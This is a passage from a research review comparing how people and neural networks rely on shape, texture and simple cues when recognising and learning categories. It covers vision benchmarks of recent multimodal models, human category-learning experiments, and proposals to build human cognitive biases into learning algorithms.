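More fragments helped people far more than they helped networks. Accuracy across networks depended mainly on the number of training images (a correlation of 0.81) and relatively little on architecture. Networks began to approach human accuracy only with about 5 billion training images. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, came close to human accuracy without adjustment.

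People did better when the fragments were short lines along the outline than when they were dots. This advantage was larger in networks trained on more data. Among 50 networks, those with a larger advantage were more accurate on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs. Lonnqvist and colleagues take this as evidence that contour integration makes networks robust, but larger training sets could have produced both the advantage and the robustness.

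They also trained small networks on fragmented images. This raised shape bias above that of a network trained on repainted images but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary colour pictures. The network trained on repainted images had barely half the human advantage for line fragments. A high score on the cue-conflict test therefore doesn't mean that a network assembles outlines as people do.

The same group was more cautious a year later. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) observe that networks can recognise objects without integrating contours, and that the two abilities seem to be independent. They also describe all the networks as far below human level on fragmented images, a harsher assessment than in the first paper.

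In another large comparison, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested people against more than 200 networks. The study appeared in *iScience* on September 17, 2026 (Voss, *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, 2026). According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into black silhouettes and others into patches of texture with no outline. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept the internal details but removed the usual outline. No network matched the human pattern across all conditions, and networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

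Voss attributes this gap to the structure of the networks rather than to data or scale. A comparison of existing networks can't establish that, and the contour experiments are evidence against it, as is a 2025 study of preschoolers by Vlad Ayzenberg and colleagues. Children aged three to five outperformed most of the vision models, and the only models that did better had more visual experience than a person could ever have (Temple University, 2025). This suggests that networks can acquire much of the missing ability from data, but need far more of it than a child does.

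### Shape in three dimensions

A silhouette leaves out shading, which also carries information about shape. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, tested whether this omission had made networks look worse than they are. They covered 100 digital 3D models with textures from other objects and rendered them from 12 angles. One set of 120,000 images kept the shading and the shadows that parts of an object cast on each other, and a matching set had only flat, textured outlines.

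Networks' texture bias was smaller with shading, so the earlier tests had probably exaggerated it. People still classified the objects by shape much better than any of the networks. Shading helped people mainly with unusual views, such as an elephant from behind, where working out the 3D form is most useful, but it helped networks most with ordinary views. Cutler and colleagues argue that the networks use shading as another surface pattern and do not infer depth from it. The study tested only two transformers and ResNet-50 with three kinds of training, all of which had learned to label single photographs.

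A network with a different training task can match people. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) studied VGGT, a network trained to predict the depth of each point and the position of each camera from several pictures of the same scene. Their test was to find the odd one out among three images, two showing one object from different angles and the third showing a different object. VGGT had no training on this task. Bonnen and colleagues gave it the images in pairs and measured its confidence in its depth estimates, since confidence should be low when two pictures don't show the same thing.

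On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people 78.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2 scored 28.5, although VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage. Human accuracy rose with VGGT's confidence, from 63% on the trials where VGGT was least confident to 93% on those where it was most confident.

This fits Elder's suggestion that naming objects is too narrow a task. VGGT has no built-in assumptions about objects, so its human-like performance came from training on scenes from many angles. The result also shows that "global shape" covers several abilities, because DINOv2 was among the best models at the visual anagrams. Bonnen and colleagues did not test whether a classifier built on VGGT would rely less on spurious features.

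### Frontier models in late 2026

The largest current models, which handle both text and images, recognise everyday objects very well, and most of their remaining visual errors are of other kinds. Inside Government's *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision* (February 2026) reported that versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing the lengths of lines or unfamiliar shapes.

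*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues) measured such failures in November 2026 with 544 simple questions, more than half of which include an image. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Under the strict score, a model has to answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times.

| Model | Single try, all questions | Strict score, all questions | Strict score, mathematics and algorithms | Strict score, vision |
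|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Across 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning hardly helped on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematics and algorithms but by only 3 on vision.

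Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models scored on a single try, so these figures don't mean that people are more accurate overall. Kelly and colleagues had also chosen questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, which makes the test harder for models than an ordinary sample would be. The clearest difference is in which questions are difficult. In the larger pool from which the final questions came, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and algorithms, and the order was reversed for the models.

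*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in 24 models, with 53% of failures due to perception and only 5% due to abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so the failures are unlikely to be random. On some spatial judgements, however, models do better than people. *FlowBench* (2026) asks about scenes where an object has moved. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6% of its questions about whether objects lay within a given distance, against 71.3% for people, who often answered as if nothing had moved. The comparison is rough because the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions.

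Miscounting keys on a ring is a failure of perception, but not necessarily a shortcut. A few of the other errors look more like shortcuts. In 8% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose key detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. *HumanSightBench* (2026) shows a face turned to the front with the eyes looking left. GPT-6 Astra and three other models answered on all three tries that the person was looking at the observer. Heads and eyes usually point the same way, so the models may have learned to rely on the direction of the head. *HumanSightBench* presents this example only as an illustration and does not establish the cause of the error or how often it happens.

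### When texture is the right cue

Texture can be a core feature rather than a spurious one. Elephants have wrinkled grey skin in every setting, so a network that labels a cat-shaped patch of that skin "elephant" is not clearly mistaken. The cue-conflict test measures how closely a network's choices resemble people's, but it can't determine whether the network relies on a feature that will stop predicting the right label when the setting changes.

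In some fields, a preference for shape would discard useful information. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on medical and satellite images and weakened the same cues as before. Most of the medical networks became much less accurate without colour, which matters for diagnosis from skin and stained tissue. Chest X-rays were the exception because they are already grey. The satellite networks depended on texture more than the others did, probably because fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline. Burgert and colleagues also cite Adriano Lucieri and others, who warn that pushing networks towards shape may be counterproductive in medical imaging, and Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper, who found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

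Shapes can also be spurious cues. Rulers in photographs of skin lesions and metal markers in chest X-rays have distinctive outlines, and a strong preference for shape would not stop a network from relying on them.

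## How people choose features when they learn new categories

The cue-conflict test uses categories that people have known since childhood, such as cats and elephants, so it shows which features they rely on but not how they came to choose them. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) studied that choice by teaching people and networks categories that were new to both.

### Artificial objects with two useful features

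Each object consisted of 30 to 55 small coloured patches on a white background. The patches formed five straight segments, whose arrangement gave the object its shape. Each of the five categories had its own shape, so a random guess was right 20% of the time. The number, size and position of the patches varied from image to image, as did the location and orientation of the whole object.

A second feature also identified the category. Depending on the experiment, it was a patch of a certain colour at a certain location, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object. Nobody told the participants what to look for. They saw each image for one second, chose a category and then learned the right answer. Each experiment had 25 participants, who each trained on 300 images, with a test after every 60.

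Malhotra and colleagues tested people on four kinds of image and used the pattern of scores to infer what each person had learned. The first kind had both features, as in training. The second, conflict images, combined the shape of one category with the second feature of another. The third had only the shape, and the fourth had only the second feature, with the segments scattered at random. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the shape or, when the image had no shape, the second feature.

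| What the person uses | Both features | Conflict | Shape only | Second feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| Second feature | high | low | low | high |
| Both | high | medium | high | high |
| Neither | low | low | low | low |

Every experiment had two versions. In the 100% version, shape and the second feature each identified the category in every training image. In the 80% version, the second feature still did, but a fifth of the training images had no coherent shape. A person who used only shape could get at most 84% of the training images right (80% plus a fifth of the rest by guessing), while a person who used only the second feature could get them all right.

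For comparison, Malhotra and colleagues calculated what an ideal learner with no preferences would do. It counts how often each value of a feature occurs in each category and adds one to every count, so that nothing is impossible. If $N_k$ is the count for value *k*, then

$$P(\text{value } k \mid \text{category}) = \frac{N_k + 1}{\sum_v (N_v + 1)}$$

In the experiment with the colour of the whole object, an ideal learner that has seen 60 images of a category in the 100% version gives that category's colour a probability of 61/65 and each of the other four colours 1/65. The numbers for shape are the same. On a conflict image, the two features therefore support their categories equally, and the learner chooses the shape's category with a probability of 49%. In the 80% version, it has seen the shape only 48 times, and this probability drops to 43% (if it ignores the shapeless images when counting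 shapes). An ideal learner would therefore use both features in both versions, and lean slightly towards colour in the 80% version, where colour is more reliable.

### People kept to shape

People relied on shape instead. When the second feature was a patch, a segment's colour or the size of the patches, they did well on every test image that had a shape. On images with only the second feature, they scored 20% to 24%, which is chance. In the 80% version, they again relied on shape and ignored the second feature, although it was the best predictor. Their scores on the second feature were 18% to 24%.

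The colour of the whole object was the exception. Almost everyone learned only shape or only colour, although the average scores looked as if people were using both. In the 100% version, 12 people relied on shape and 13 on colour. In the 80% version, 7 relied on shape and 18 on colour. Nobody switched from one to the other during training.

The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In the 100% version, it learned to use shape to some extent in three of the four experiments, but it relied more on the second feature in all four. In the 80% version, it used the second feature almost exclusively. VGG-16 and AlexNet showed the same pattern.

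Malhotra and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted photographs, which give a network a preference for shape. In the 100% version, this network used shape more than the ordinary one did. In the 80% version, it switched to the second feature, even when they froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last. Evidently the frozen layers still carried information about patches, colours and sizes, and a new final layer could use it. Training on repainted images had made shape easier to use without making the network ignore other features. This fits the experiments on Waterbirds, where retraining the last layer was enough to change which feature a network relied on.

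The comparison isn't entirely fair because people saw 300 images, while the networks trained on 2,000 until they stopped improving. Malhotra and colleagues concede that with much more practice some people might have switched to a better feature, such as patch size. But the networks favoured the second feature from the start of training, so the amount of training can't fully explain the difference.

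Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, matched the conditions more closely. They showed 24 children aged five to seven six pairs of objects for each new category, naming the category for one, three or all six pairs. A small convolutional network trained on the same kind of pairs. Shape, size or surface pattern defined the category. In the harder condition, irrelevant features made the defining one difficult to spot, and the scores with all six pairs named were:

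| Defining feature | Children | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90% | 60% |
| Pattern | 82% | 93% |
| Size | 48% | 100% |

The order is completely reversed between the two columns. The scores themselves aren't directly comparable across columns, because the children's score counts only the category members they picked out, while the networks' score also counts the objects they correctly left out. A child who said yes to everything would have scored 100%. The order within each column doesn't depend on comparing children's scores with networks' scores.

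### When there is no shape to learn

People might ignore a patch because shape distracts them, or because they can't learn to use the patch at all. To find out which, Malhotra and colleagues removed the shapes from training and gave four groups of ten people 500 images each.

| Second feature | Score when shape was also available | Score when there was no shape |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the whole object | about half the people or more used it | 98.7% |
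| Average size of patches | chance | 52.4% |
| Colour of one segment | chance | 21.5% |
| One patch | chance | 17.5% |

The networks learned all four features. People couldn't learn the segment or the patch even when no other feature predicted the category. In another experiment, Malhotra and colleagues told people which feature to look for, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time and raised the reward, but scores for the segment and the patch stayed at chance. In a pilot study, people who had to remember the position of one patch typically clicked within a quarter of a patch's width of it, so poor eyesight doesn't explain the failure.

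Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the task overloads people's memory. To find the segment that matters, a person has to remember five colours, compare them with the colours in earlier images of the same category, and do this for five categories at once. Networks don't have this limit, and can even learn to sort a million images of random noise into a thousand arbitrary classes.

"Shape bias" here covers both a preference for shape and an inability to learn some other features. Patch size is the clearest case of preference, since people could partly learn it on its own but ignored it when shape was available. People were unable to learn the segment and the patch, and shape had little to do with that.

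Either one can protect a person from a shortcut. Networks sometimes classify photographs by a single telltale pixel, a mistake that people who can't learn to use one patch among 50 won't make. The conflict images show this protection if the patch is treated as a spurious feature that no longer correlates with the category. People stayed accurate on those images, while the networks' accuracy collapsed. But people hadn't judged the patch to be a shortcut, and nothing in the training images made it spurious. In the 80% version, it was the more reliable feature. If it had been a real sign of disease in a scan, the networks would have found it and people would have kept guessing.

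With the large coloured object, most people in the 80% version relied on colour, which was also the feature that networks in earlier experiments learned most readily. These results give little reason to think that people would resist a spurious feature that is simple and covers the whole object.

### Where the preference for shape comes from

If people learn their preference for shape from experience, developers might be able to teach it to a network the same way, but if the preference depends on the brain's structure, they would have to build something similar into the network.

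The preference got its name in 1988, when Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones gave an unfamiliar object an invented name and asked which other objects had the same name. Two- and three-year-olds, like adults, chose objects of the same shape, even if the size or texture was different. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues reviewed the next 30 years of research in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. They judged the 1988 study too small by today's standards, but later work has shown the effect to be one of the more reliable in the field.

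The best evidence that the preference for shape is learned comes from an experiment in which children acquired it early. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, taught eight 17-month-olds four invented names in weekly play sessions over seven weeks. Each name applied to two objects that had the same shape but differed in everything else. When the children then heard a new name for an object they had never seen and had to choose another object with that name, they picked the one of the same shape 70% of the time. Eight untrained children did so 34% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance. During the study, the trained children also learned roughly 41 new object names outside the laboratory, compared with 14 for the untrained children.

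A second experiment showed that the names mattered. Children who played with the same objects without hearing names learned to attend to the shapes of those objects, but did not extend the habit to new objects (32%). Children whose four names went with colours and textures did not do so either (34%). Each group had eight children, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference appeared in both experiments.

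The preference for shape also varies with experience in ways we wouldn't expect if it were an inborn rule. Kucker and colleagues report that a child's vocabulary predicts it better than age does. It also depends on the language a child is learning. When an object has eyes or other signs of being an animal, two-year-olds learning English still go by shape, while those learning Japanese, whose grammar distinguishes animate from inanimate things, go by both shape and texture.

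Diesendruck and Bloom (2003) argue in *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?* that children match objects by shape because they believe things of the same kind tend to have the same shape, not because they simply associate shape with words. Names bring out this preference because they refer to kinds. The researchers showed 48 three-year-olds an object and three possible matches. Some children heard a name for the object and had to find another with that name, some had to find one "of the same kind" without hearing a name, and the rest had to find one that "goes with" the first. In four trials, children chose the object with the same shape an average of 3.1 times when matching by name, 3.2 times when matching by kind and 1.9 times when choosing what goes with the object, where chance is 1.3. Two-year-olds gave similar results.

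This is good evidence that the preference isn't confined to naming. It is weaker evidence that the preference isn't learned, because children of two or three already know many object names and could have learned from them that objects of the same kind tend to have the same shape. Smith and colleagues leave open whether children need an inborn ability to perceive shape before names can direct their attention to it.

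A network can learn to prefer shape without having that preference built in. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) repeated the toddler experiment with neural networks. Their simplest network received an object's shape, colour and texture as three separate patterns of the same size. Before training, it matched new objects by shape 35% of the time. After it learned four names from three examples each, this rose to 80%.

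A small convolutional network needed more examples to learn from pictures, where it had to work out shape from pixels. It reached a shape preference of 75% after six examples of each of eight categories, or 48 images. When the names went with colour instead, it reached a colour preference of 73% after only six images, since a single pixel is enough to reveal a colour. Networks can therefore learn either preference, but they need far less data to learn the one based on the more available feature.

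Feinman and Lake didn't test whether the preference for shape would survive new training in which another feature worked better. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, people's preference survived such training and the networks' did not. Malhotra and colleagues take this as a sign that the human preference has a different source, the limits of human cognition. That inference may not hold, because learned habits can persist in people too. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, point to earlier experiments in which people first learned that colour was irrelevant to a judgement, and then went through hundreds of trials without noticing that it now gave the right answer every time.

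Learning seems to explain why children come to expect names to go with shapes, while limited memory seems to explain why adults can't learn to use the colour of one segment even when someone tells them to. In neural networks, copying the human preference for shape may be easier than making it last. A developer can give a network this preference with a few dozen well-chosen images, but ordinary training on new data can remove it.

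### People also settle for simple rules

People who ignore hard features can still adopt an easy rule that is often wrong. Rubruck and colleagues taught 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in wings, antennae and body pattern. Sorting by one of these features gave the right answer for six of the bugs and the wrong answer for the other two.

When the bugs appeared in random order, people learned the simple rule first. In the first block of training they got only 44% of the exceptions right, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the rule gives the wrong answer for them. By the third block, 48% of people were following the rule alone and 25% had also learned the exceptions. When training ended after 240 trials, 30% still followed the rule alone, though there were only two exceptions to remember.

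Rubruck and colleagues trained a small network on each person's exact sequence of trials, choosing the learning rate and amount of noise to match people's accuracy. The networks ended up much like the people, with 40% following the rule alone and 41% also learning the exceptions, compared with 44% of people. The matched accuracy explains some of this agreement, but changing the order of training also shifted both networks and people in the same direction. The table shows how many had learned the rule and its exceptions by the final test.

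| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | 65% | 51% |
| Random | 44% | 41% |
| Exceptions become rarer | 19% | 29% |

All three groups saw each bug equally often. In this task, then, people show much the same preference for simple rules that produces shortcuts in networks, although people and networks differ in which rules are simple for them.

### Prior knowledge and spurious links

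People can also perceive a relationship between unrelated things or overestimate a weak one, an error psychologists call illusory correlation. Prior knowledge might reduce such errors by making some connections more plausible than others. Prentis and Bakkour (2025) tested this with 100 people and an imaginary robot factory in *A semantic bias for accurate predictive learning in multidimensional environments*.

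On each trial, participants saw a target robot with two parts. They then assembled a "builder" robot from two other parts and saw what it produced. Each part of the builder always produced one particular part of the new robot. Suppose builder part A1 produces A2, and B1 produces B2. A person who uses A1 and B1 together sees A2 and B2 appear at once, so it looks as if A1 might also produce B2, and B1 might also produce A2. These two links are spurious and will mislead anyone who later uses A1 without B1.

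For half the participants, the true links stayed within a category, so heads produced heads and arms produced arms, while for the other half they crossed categories, so a head might produce an arm. Prentis and Bakkour used participants' choices to estimate how much they relied on the true and spurious links they had recently seen. The advantage of true over spurious links was larger when the true links stayed within a category, by 0.88 on the scale of their statistical model (95% interval 0.19 to 1.59). They call this a semantic bias, meaning that what people already know about how things are related influences what they learn.

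The longer version, *Overcoming distortion in multidimensional predictive representation* by Prentis and Bakkour, appeared in *eLife* with three reviews. One reviewer found it unsurprising that spurious correlations mislead people and that structure helps, and noted that the paper left out research on illusory correlation and superstitious behaviour. The same reviewer doubted that people start the task believing that a robot's head should produce a head, since people routinely build machines that look nothing like their products. Participants may instead have noticed the pattern during the task. Another reviewer thought the study was about matching categories rather than meaning.

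Several predictions also failed. The bias should have helped people with new combinations of parts, the closest thing in the study to an out-of-distribution test, but Prentis and Bakkour found no benefit. About a quarter of participants didn't seem to learn the task. One reviewer worried that the sample was too small to detect some effects. In their reply, Prentis and Bakkour planned a new experiment with longer chains of cause and effect and a direct measure of which parts people consider related. They also planned to use the more modest name "conceptual bias".

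The design also left out the case that matters most for shortcuts, where the true link crosses categories but the spurious one doesn't. When the true links crossed categories, the spurious ones did too, so a preference for links within a category couldn't mislead anyone. If a head had appeared to produce a head but really produced an arm, the same preference would have favoured the spurious link.

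## The case for building human cognitive biases into networks

The adults in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments stayed accurate when a patch that had predicted the category stopped doing so, because they had never managed to learn the connection. Fabi and Hagendorff give a general reason to expect benefits from such limits. People have to learn with little time, data and computing power, and they can't copy knowledge from one brain to another. Cognitive biases help them cope with these constraints. Networks have not developed under the same constraints. By one estimate, speaking all the text used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, would take 5,000 years.

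Fabi and Hagendorff propose copying human cognitive biases into learning algorithms. They expect this to help networks learn from less data and generalise better out of distribution. They call the idea tentative and don't offer a technical design.

The argument for building human biases into networks relies on Gigerenzer's view that a heuristic is "ecologically rational" if it suits the environment where it is used. On this view, biases become flaws mainly when the environment doesn't match the one they evolved for, as in an artificial laboratory task. Gigerenzer and his colleagues also regard accuracy as the main benefit of heuristics and saved effort as a by-product, because under high uncertainty a person who ignores some of the information can make better predictions than one who uses it all.

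Fabi and Hagendorff recommend biases for noisy or changing settings, which is also where shortcuts do harm. They expect complex methods to work better in stable environments with plenty of data, such as chess or Go.

### Take-the-best

One of Gigerenzer's heuristics, take-the-best, chooses between two options using a single cue. A person checks the cues in order of validity, which is how often a cue is right when it favours one option over the other. The first cue that favours either option decides the matter, and the person ignores the rest. Suppose someone has to say which of two towns is larger (the figures are invented):

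| Cue | Validity | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an airport | 90% | yes | yes |
| Has a university | 80% | yes | no |
| Has a cathedral | 60% | no | yes |
| Lies on a river | 55% | no | yes |

Both towns have an airport, so the person moves on to the university and picks town A.

Ignoring the last two cues doesn't change the answer here. If the cues are independent, the best rule adds the logarithms of their odds. The university contributes ln(80/20) = 1.39 for town A, while the cathedral and the river together contribute 0.41 + 0.20 = 0.61 for town B. If the cathedral and river cues had validities of 75% and 70%, they would contribute 1.95, and town B would be the better answer. This is why Fabi and Hagendorff say that take-the-best suits environments where some cues matter much more than others, or where cues largely repeat each other.

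Take-the-best would prevent some shortcuts. In Hermann and colleagues' artificial data, networks relied too much on an amplified feature with 85% predictivity, although the core feature had 90%. Take-the-best would use only the more predictive core feature. Its accuracy would be 90%, compared with 90.7% for the best combination of the two features, but it would stay at 90% however the other feature changed.

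But in the cow example, the ground gives the right answer 95% of the time and the animal's shape 90% of the time. Take-the-best ranks cues by how well they worked in the past, so it can't help when the spurious feature worked best. Here it would rank the ground first and make no use of the animal's shape, whereas the ordinary network on Waterbirds made at least some use of the bird.

Take-the-best also doesn't explain how Malhotra and colleagues' participants avoided the shortcut. When an image had no shape, a person using take-the-best would have moved on to the next cue, which identified the category perfectly. The participants guessed, because they hadn't learned that cue at all.

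Take-the-best is also hard to apply to image networks. It needs a list of separate cues with known validities, but an image network receives pixels and has to find the cues itself. Fabi and Hagendorff acknowledge that nobody yet knows in detail how to combine simple heuristics with machine learning architectures.

### Bias, variance and the size of the sample

The argument that ignoring information improves accuracy depends on a standard result in statistics, where "bias" has yet another meaning. Imagine training the same kind of model on many different samples from one source. Its bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is how much the prediction changes from sample to sample. If $f(x)$ is the true value at input *x*, $\hat f(x)$ the model's prediction and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the observed value *y*, the expected squared error is

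$$E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\hat f(x)]}_{\text{variance}} + \sigma^2$$

A simple model can have more bias and still make smaller errors. For a linear model with *k* weights, *n* training examples and a noise variance of 1, the variance is about *k/n*. Compare a model that uses 20 cues and has no bias with one that uses a single cue and has a squared bias of 0.2 because it ignores the other 19. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, their errors are:

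| Training examples | 20 cues | One cue |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.500 | 0.225 |
| 95 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.203 |
| 4,000 | 0.005 | 0.200 |

With 40 examples, the one-cue model has less than half the error of the other. With more than 95, it is worse.

Fabi and Hagendorff extend this reasoning to distribution shift, writing that overfitting gets worse the more training and test data differ. This conflates variance with shortcut learning. Variance comes from a small sample and shrinks as the sample grows, but a shortcut comes from the source of the sample, so more photographs from the same pastures and deserts don't remove it. The resulting error on a beach is a bias relative to the new source, which reducing variance can't correct.

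Fabi and Hagendorff regard several common remedies for overfitting as human-like biases that developers already use without calling them that, so existing experiments are relevant to their argument. Stopping training early, for example, resembles people's limited time, and penalising large weights forces a network to be simpler. On Waterbirds, however, Sagawa and colleagues found that a much stronger weight penalty lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training and helped only when combined with group DRO. Early stopping carries a similar risk, since Li and colleagues' networks relied on colour, the shortcut, early in training and on the digit's shape later.

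Fabi and Hagendorff's empirical evidence comes mostly from comparisons between simple and complex methods, not from networks with added biases. In a forecasting competition with 61 methods and 100,000 datasets, simple statistical models did better than pure machine learning. The winner combined a simple smoothing formula with a neural network. In 30 classification tasks from medicine, sport and economics, decision trees with only a few questions did about as well as logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

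Their most relevant example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from 45 variables based on 50 million search queries. A heuristic that relied on the most recent information was more accurate. This may be because search habits can change when the amount of flu does not, whereas recent flu levels stay closely tied to current ones. If so, the heuristic did better because the one cue it kept was a core feature. A rule that kept only one search term would have been just as simple, but changes in search habits could still have made it inaccurate.

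### Shortcuts as clever cues

Fabi and Hagendorff's discussion of shortcut learning weakens their own case. They suggest that a shortcut is the machine equivalent of the "one-clever-cue" heuristics that animals use. One of these is the gaze heuristic, in which an animal or a person catches a moving object by running so that the angle of gaze to it stays constant. Their machine example is Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network, which used metal markers on the X-rays. They argue that relying on such a marker is a perfectly valid method in the network's own environment, and that if the network fails at another hospital, the fault lies with the researchers for not supplying varied enough data.

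(They also write that the network "failed completely" on images from a new hospital, but its AUC of 0.815 there was well above chance.)

The network did what its training rewarded, and the data didn't specify the task. But the gaze heuristic works because of the geometry of moving objects, which is the same on every field, while the marker predicts pneumonia only because one hospital happened to contribute more sick patients than the other. Evolution has also tested animals' heuristics over many generations in varied surroundings, which would have weeded out most cues that work in only one place. A network trained on one dataset hasn't gone through that selection.

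If a shortcut is a fast and frugal heuristic, then networks already have the kind of bias that Fabi and Hagendorff want to give them, and adding more is no reason to expect fewer shortcuts. To reduce shortcuts, a bias would have to favour cues that hold in other environments, and a simple or human-like bias won't necessarily do that. Fabi and Hagendorff say that a deeper understanding than shortcut learning is worth aiming for, but they don't explain which human bias would produce it.

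### Two biases in a spam filter

Fabi and Hagendorff found very few deliberate attempts to build cognitive biases into a learning algorithm. In one, Gadzinski and Castello combined simple decision trees with groups of neural networks to help people decide on loans. The networks estimated how uncertain each prediction was, which reduced overconfident predictions.

Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa (2018), in *A machine learning model with human cognitive biases*, built into a spam filter two biases that are logically invalid but often useful. Symmetric bias is the tendency to infer "if *q*, then *p*" from "if *p*, then *q*". A person who knows that rain makes the ground wet may see wet ground and conclude that it rained, although a sprinkler could have been on. Mutual exclusivity bias is the tendency to infer "if not *p*, then not *q*" from the same statement. A boy whose mother says that he can't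 play unless he cleans his room will assume that he can play once it is clean. This bias may also help children learn words, since a child who knows what a hippopotamus is called won't use that name for an elephant.

Taniguchi and colleagues started with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each word in a message as separate evidence. For each word, let *a* be the probability that a spam message contains it and *b* the probability that it doesn't. Let *c* and *d* be the same two probabilities for legitimate messages. Ordinary naive Bayes uses *a*/(*a* + *b*) as the probability of the word in spam. The new filter instead uses a formula from an existing model of human inference, called the loosely symmetric model:

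$$P_{LS}(\text{word} \mid \text{spam}) = \frac{a + B}{a + b + A + B}, \qquad A = \frac{ac}{a+c}, \quad B = \frac{bd}{b+d}$$

Without the two added terms, *A* and *B*, this is the ordinary probability. With them, the filter's spam estimate also depends on how often the word appears in legitimate messages. According to Taniguchi and colleagues, the loosely symmetric model matches human judgements better than models that apply one of the biases in full.

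They tested the filter on two public email collections, one with 5,797 messages (33% spam) and the other with 2,893 (17% spam). Half of each collection served as test data. The training sets were small, starting at 40 messages of each kind, and some contained far more legitimate messages than spam. The main measure was the F-measure, which combines the share of spam a filter catches with the share of the messages it flags that are spam.

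When spam made up a fixed share of the training set, between 17% and 50%, the new filter did better than ordinary naive Bayes. But with only 25 spam messages in training, it caught less spam as the number of legitimate messages grew, a problem ordinary naive Bayes didn't have. Taniguchi and colleagues corrected for the imbalance by also weighting each word by its share of all the words in a class. This enhanced filter had the best F-measure overall, ahead of a small neural network, a random forest and three other standard methods. But word share isn't a human bias, and they conclude that human biases may not be powerful enough on their own.

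The formula also suggests a less psychological explanation for the gains. Since *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* both equal 1, the denominators for spam and for legitimate mail are the same. The evidence from a word then depends only on the ratio

$$\frac{a + B}{c + B}$$

so the two biases amount to adding the same number to both probabilities. Suppose a word appears in two of 40 spam messages and none of 40 legitimate ones. Without any correction, naive Bayes would treat it as proof of spam. With the formula, it favours spam by only 1.10 to 1. This is a form of smoothing, like adding one to every count, and smoothing reduces variance in small samples whether or not people do anything similar.

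The experiments don't show whether the filter relies less on spurious features. The share of spam sometimes differed between training and test data, which is a kind of distribution shift. But all the messages came from the same collections, so a word that happened to correlate with spam in the training data would have correlated with it in the test data too. A later paper, *Self-incremental learning vector quantization with human cognitive biases*, used the same two biases in another algorithm, again to learn from few examples.

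### From "cows imply grass" to "grass implies cow"

Symmetric bias could make some shortcuts worse. Most cows stand on grass, but most photographs of grass contain no cow. A learner with a symmetric bias will tend to infer "if there is grass, it is a cow" from "if it is a cow, there is grass". Mutual exclusivity then turns that into "if there is no grass, it isn't a cow", which would lead the learner to miss a cow on a beach, just as a classifier that relies on the background does.

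The loosely symmetric formula shows how large the effect can be. In an invented set of 1,000 photographs, 20 show a cow. Nineteen of the cows stand on grass, and 281 of the other 980 photographs also show grass.

| | Actual share | Loosely symmetric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, when there is a cow | 95% | 52% |
| A cow, when there is grass | 6% | 44% |

The formula brings the two figures closer together. It overstates how strongly grass indicates a cow by a factor of seven, largely because it does not account for how rare cows are.

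The effect is milder in Taniguchi and colleagues' filter, which treats the classes as equally common. Suppose the classes are cows and camels, the ground matches the animal 95% of the time, and the shape gives the right answer 90% of the time. For a cow on sand, ordinary naive Bayes counts the sand as 19 to 1 in favour of a camel and the shape as 9 to 1 in favour of a cow, so it classifies the animal as a camel. The loosely symmetric version reduces these odds to 10.2 to 1 and 5.2 to 1. The biases weaken both cues, but the ground is still the stronger one, so the answer is still "camel".

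### Misjudged probabilities in preference training

Work on training language models has drawn on a different human bias, the misjudging of probabilities. It is part of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. People feel losses more strongly than gains. They also give extreme outcomes too much weight and typical ones too little. One common formula for the second tendency replaces *a*, the probability of an outcome at least as good as a given one, with

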